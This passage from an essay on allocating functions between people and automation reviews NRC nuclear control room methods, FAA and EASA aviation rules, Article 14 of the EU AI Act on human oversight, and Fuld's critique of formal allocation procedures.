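The ninth question departs most clearly from the rule of giving each function to the human or the machine, whichever performs it better. Pulliam and colleagues reason that the crew is present and paid for, so it makes sense to give it work, particularly work that shows it what the plant is doing. This helps a little with the problem of the controller who loses track of the traffic.

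Their rules for the meeting are also sensible. The chair comes from outside the engineering and human factors design teams. The chair makes the final decision, even against the majority, and must record the reason and any important dissent. The team spends only a few minutes on each function and accepts its best first guess, because stricter tests come later.

There are six of these tests:

- Can people, treated as components, meet the demands of the task?
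- Can they meet them as human beings working within the planned organisation?
- Is the balance of costs acceptable?
- Are the assumptions about training, procedures and staffing adequate?
- Will the crew have enough information to know the state of the plant?
- Will operators find the job acceptable?

A function that fails any of the tests goes back for redesign. When Pulliam and colleagues adapted the method to existing plants, they dropped the tests of cost, organisation and job satisfaction. This is practical because reviewers can't do much about these in a finished control room, but it means that the quality of the operator's job counts mainly while the plant is being designed.

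### Putting crews in the simulator

Early in a design there is nothing to try out, so all six tests may consist of argument. Later, the review model calls for validation, in which operating crews work through accidents in a simulator of the finished control room. For emergency cooling, the most revealing scenario is one in which the automatic start fails and the crew has to notice that no water is flowing and start the pumps by hand. Revision 2 of the model explicitly requires the allocation analysis to cover monitoring automatic functions and taking over from them, so an applicant who assigns the start to the machine must still analyse the crew's part in it.

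Suppose the safety analysis allows ten minutes to start the pumps, and all eight test crews do it within six. Eight successes out of eight are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with crews failing up to 31% of the time. Crews in a test also expect something to break. A simulator test can therefore expose a bad allocation, such as one where crews take eleven minutes, more easily than it can prove a good one.

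*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* includes the example of a steam generator tube rupture, a scenario that some new reactors would eliminate. The reactor shuts down automatically, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator, and automation could carry out much of that procedure. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves water over the fuel without anyone controlling it. A rule that the NRC proposed in October 2024 would have applicants allocate safety functions to such physical effects as well as to people and machines.

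Giving a function to gravity changes the old two-column comparison, but people still play a part in that function. The NRC staff note that a maintenance worker who leaves a bypass valve closed, or refits a part wrongly, can weaken natural circulation. This kind of error happens outside the control room, possibly months before the accident, when no operator is watching for it.

The same review identifies a gap in the guidance for adaptive automation. An earlier NRC evaluation found the existing guidance adequate for reviewing how operators monitor these systems and detect failures, but not for reviewing what triggers a change of allocation or how the operator's role then changes. An applicant whose computer takes over the isolation procedure when the crew is overloaded would have to justify that trigger with little guidance on what counts as a good one.

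### What the FAA took from Billings

Aviation regulators have relied more on general rules for the design of automation. The 2003 edition of the FAA human factors design standard, since revised, covers systems the agency buys, such as equipment for air traffic controllers. It turns several of Billings's principles into requirements. Its rules are compulsory if they use "shall" and recommended if they use "should".

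| Rule | Strength | Main source cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation does not remove the user from command | Shall | Billings |
| Designers automate only if performance improves without reducing people's involvement or awareness | Shall | Billings |
| Users have relevant and meaningful tasks, however much the machine does | Shall | Billings, with another report |
| Automation behaves predictably | Shall | Billings |
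| Automation resists and tolerates errors | Should | Billings |
| Users can override automation, unless they have too little time to decide | Should | Inagaki, with others |

The first and last rows fit together awkwardly, because command is compulsory but the override that makes it useful is only recommended, with an exception for emergencies. Perhaps the FAA could do no better with two authors who disagreed about final authority. A manufacturer can therefore argue that a controller is in command of a system even if the controller cannot overrule it in the last few seconds.

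The second rule has the opposite problem, because it forbids too much if read literally. An aid that projects aircraft paths reduces the controller's involvement in projecting them, so the FAA could not buy it, even if it prevented collisions. Buyers presumably read the rule as a warning against losses of involvement that matter, so they still have to judge which losses matter, which the rule seemed to make unnecessary.

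The standard's testing rules are easier to enforce because a buyer can check whether a manufacturer followed them, while it is much harder to check whether a controller's tasks are "meaningful". The rules require tests before the system enters service, in realistic conditions and with representative users. These must cover how the system behaves when the automation fails as well as when it works.

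### EASA's classes of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how they divide work with a person. The classes below follow its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, with an aid for air traffic controllers as the example. The lower classes correspond closely to the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues' model.

| Class | Division of work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
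| 1A | The system gathers or analyses information | It highlights two aircraft on converging paths |
| 1B | The system supports a person's decision | It suggests a turn |
| 2A | The person directs the system, which carries out the action | It sends the turn that the controller chose |
| 2B | The system decides and acts while the person supervises | It chooses and sends turns, and the controller can step in |
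| 3A | The system decides and acts, and the person steps in after an alert | It separates the traffic and calls the controller when it cannot cope |
| 3B | The system works without supervision | It separates the traffic alone |

EASA also distinguishes cooperation (class 2A), where the division of tasks is fixed in advance, from collaboration (class 2B), where the person and the system can change it together as they work.

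The amount of evidence EASA expects depends on the system's class and on how dangerous a failure would be. This gives the scheme more practical effect than most scales of automation, but it also gives developers a reason to understate a system's role. If controllers accept 99% of the suggested turns without checking them, a system in class 1B works much like one in class 2B, and a regulator can discover this only by watching people use it.

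EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. Until EASA adopts a final version, the classes are non-binding guidance for applicants. Even under binding rules, the manufacturer would still decide how much its system does, and the class would determine what the manufacturer has to prove.

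### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many organisations that have never heard of function allocation. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. It requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

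- **understand** what it can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly;
- **notice** anomalies and unexpected performance, while staying aware of the tendency to rely on a machine too much;
- **override** it, by deciding not to use it or by disregarding or reversing its output;
- **stop** it, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act divides the work of arranging this between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

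| Provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- |
| Builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible | Uses the system according to the instructions |
| Identifies measures that the deployer should put in place | Assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Explains the system's limits and the oversight measures in the instructions | Monitors the system, reports serious incidents and keeps its logs for at least six months |

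These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but an amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved the date to 2 August 2028. Certified aircraft are handled separately, through aviation rules that have to take the Act's requirements into account. This is partly why EASA made its proposal.

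Article 14 requires a supervisory role but does not specify which functions to automate. Suppose one bank has a loan officer decide every application, using an automated score as advice. Another lets the system decide every application while an officer monitors statistics on a screen and can reverse any decision. Both banks could have someone who understands the system and can overrule or stop it, even though the officer does most of the deciding at the first bank and almost none at the second. EU data protection law comes closer to settling the choice because it restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing.

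Article 14 clearly allocates a function to people in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can be this specific when they have a particular use in mind, but a single rule for hiring, credit, policing and medical devices could hardly be so detailed.

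It is harder to tell whether the supervisor will do the job well. People are bad at monitoring reliable machines, and Article 14 addresses this by making them aware of overreliance, which may not change what they do. The article sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. However, regulators could read the word "effectively" as requiring evidence that supervisors catch a reasonable share of planted errors. If they read it as requiring only a trained person and a stop button, the second bank could comply with an officer who never reverses a decision.

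### Do the procedures change any designs?

Robert Fuld, who had worked on nuclear plant design, attacked formal allocation as "the fiction of function allocation" and revisited the argument in a 2000 article. He thought it was useful as a theory but not as a practical method. Engineers usually start from an existing plant and change only what they need to, so the equipment already determines most of the allocation. A document that derives the allocation from first principles therefore misdescribes how it was decided.

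The history gives him some support. In 1979 and 1980, the firm that later developed the NUREG/CR-3331 method studied defence projects whose regulations required function allocation. Pulliam and colleagues report that the literature contained no case of orderly function allocation across a whole system. The firm therefore had an interest in this finding, and orderly allocations may have gone unpublished. But six years after the method appeared, Knee and Schryver wrote that final designs still rarely reflected explicit attention to the operator's role. They suggested that designers knew too little about human performance, lacked the resources to study it or did not see the need.

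Older, Waterson and Clegg reviewed task allocation methods in 1997 and found that Fitts-type lists were still the most widely used technique. But Knee and Schryver say such lists had minimal impact on designs. Engineers could not turn a general statement such as "people reason inductively" into a decision about a valve.

The newer Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plan shows how a real applicant works. The review model would have allowed the company to analyse only the differences from an earlier plant, but its analysis covered more. Its analysts rate the workload, the time available and the complexity of each decision. They then allocate each action to people, machines or both on human factors grounds, ignoring cost and technical feasibility. They compare the resulting allocation with the existing plant design and log every difference as a discrepancy, which a team must track until it is resolved.

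So far this looks like a genuine check, but three features of the plan suit Fuld's argument:

- The plant design already defines the actions that follow a failure of the preferred equipment as manual. The plan says that considering automation for them is therefore "unwarranted".
- Where the safety analysis relies on an operator's action, the allocation analysis has to confirm that a person performs it.
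- The plan lists the contents of the final report, and they include the conclusion that actions "have been allocated appropriately".

The last of these is less serious than it sounds, because the conclusion reflects how the team resolves the discrepancies. The first is more troubling. Crews take backup actions when the preferred equipment has failed and they are under the most pressure, so these actions seem a poor choice for exemption. Under the plan, analysts do study them later, but as human tasks, so by then they are considering how to help a person do the work and no longer whether a person should do it.

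This is one company's plan for one reactor, so it cannot show what most applicants do. For their review, the NRC staff screened thousands of publications and kept 123, of which over 39% described clearly qualitative methods and nearly 25% quantitative ones. These percentages do not show what most applicants do either, or how often any of the methods changed a design.

Defenders of the procedures can accept most of Fuld's history and still want the documents. Suppose designers copied a manual switch between water sources from an older plant, and wrote afterwards that the operator has 20 minutes to make the switch. A reviewer can check that claim, and if the new plant has larger pumps that empty the tank in 12 minutes, the justification fails, whatever order the designers worked in. Under Revision 2 of the review model, applicants should also keep the analysis current while the design develops,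 then retain it until decommissioning as a reference for later modifications. Engineers who fit larger pumps 15 years later can then find out from the analysis that the allocation depended on the old ones, which they could not learn from the hardware alone.

This seems a good defence, but it depends on who can read the document and what happens when a check fails. The public version of the Mitsubishi plan leaves out most of the method, so almost nobody outside the NRC can challenge it in detail. Revision 2 says that experience at earlier plants should lead to changes in allocation where necessary. But when that experience reveals a problem, Revision 2 also asks for an analysis that justifies the original allocation and identifies solutions such as training, staff selection and procedures. An applicant could therefore resolve every discrepancy without reallocating any functions.

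Applicants could help settle the argument by reporting how they resolved each discrepancy. If a project logged 40 discrepancies and 15 led to a different division of work, the procedure shaped the design. If all 40 led only to extra training or revised instructions, Fuld was right about that project, although the training may still have helped operators.
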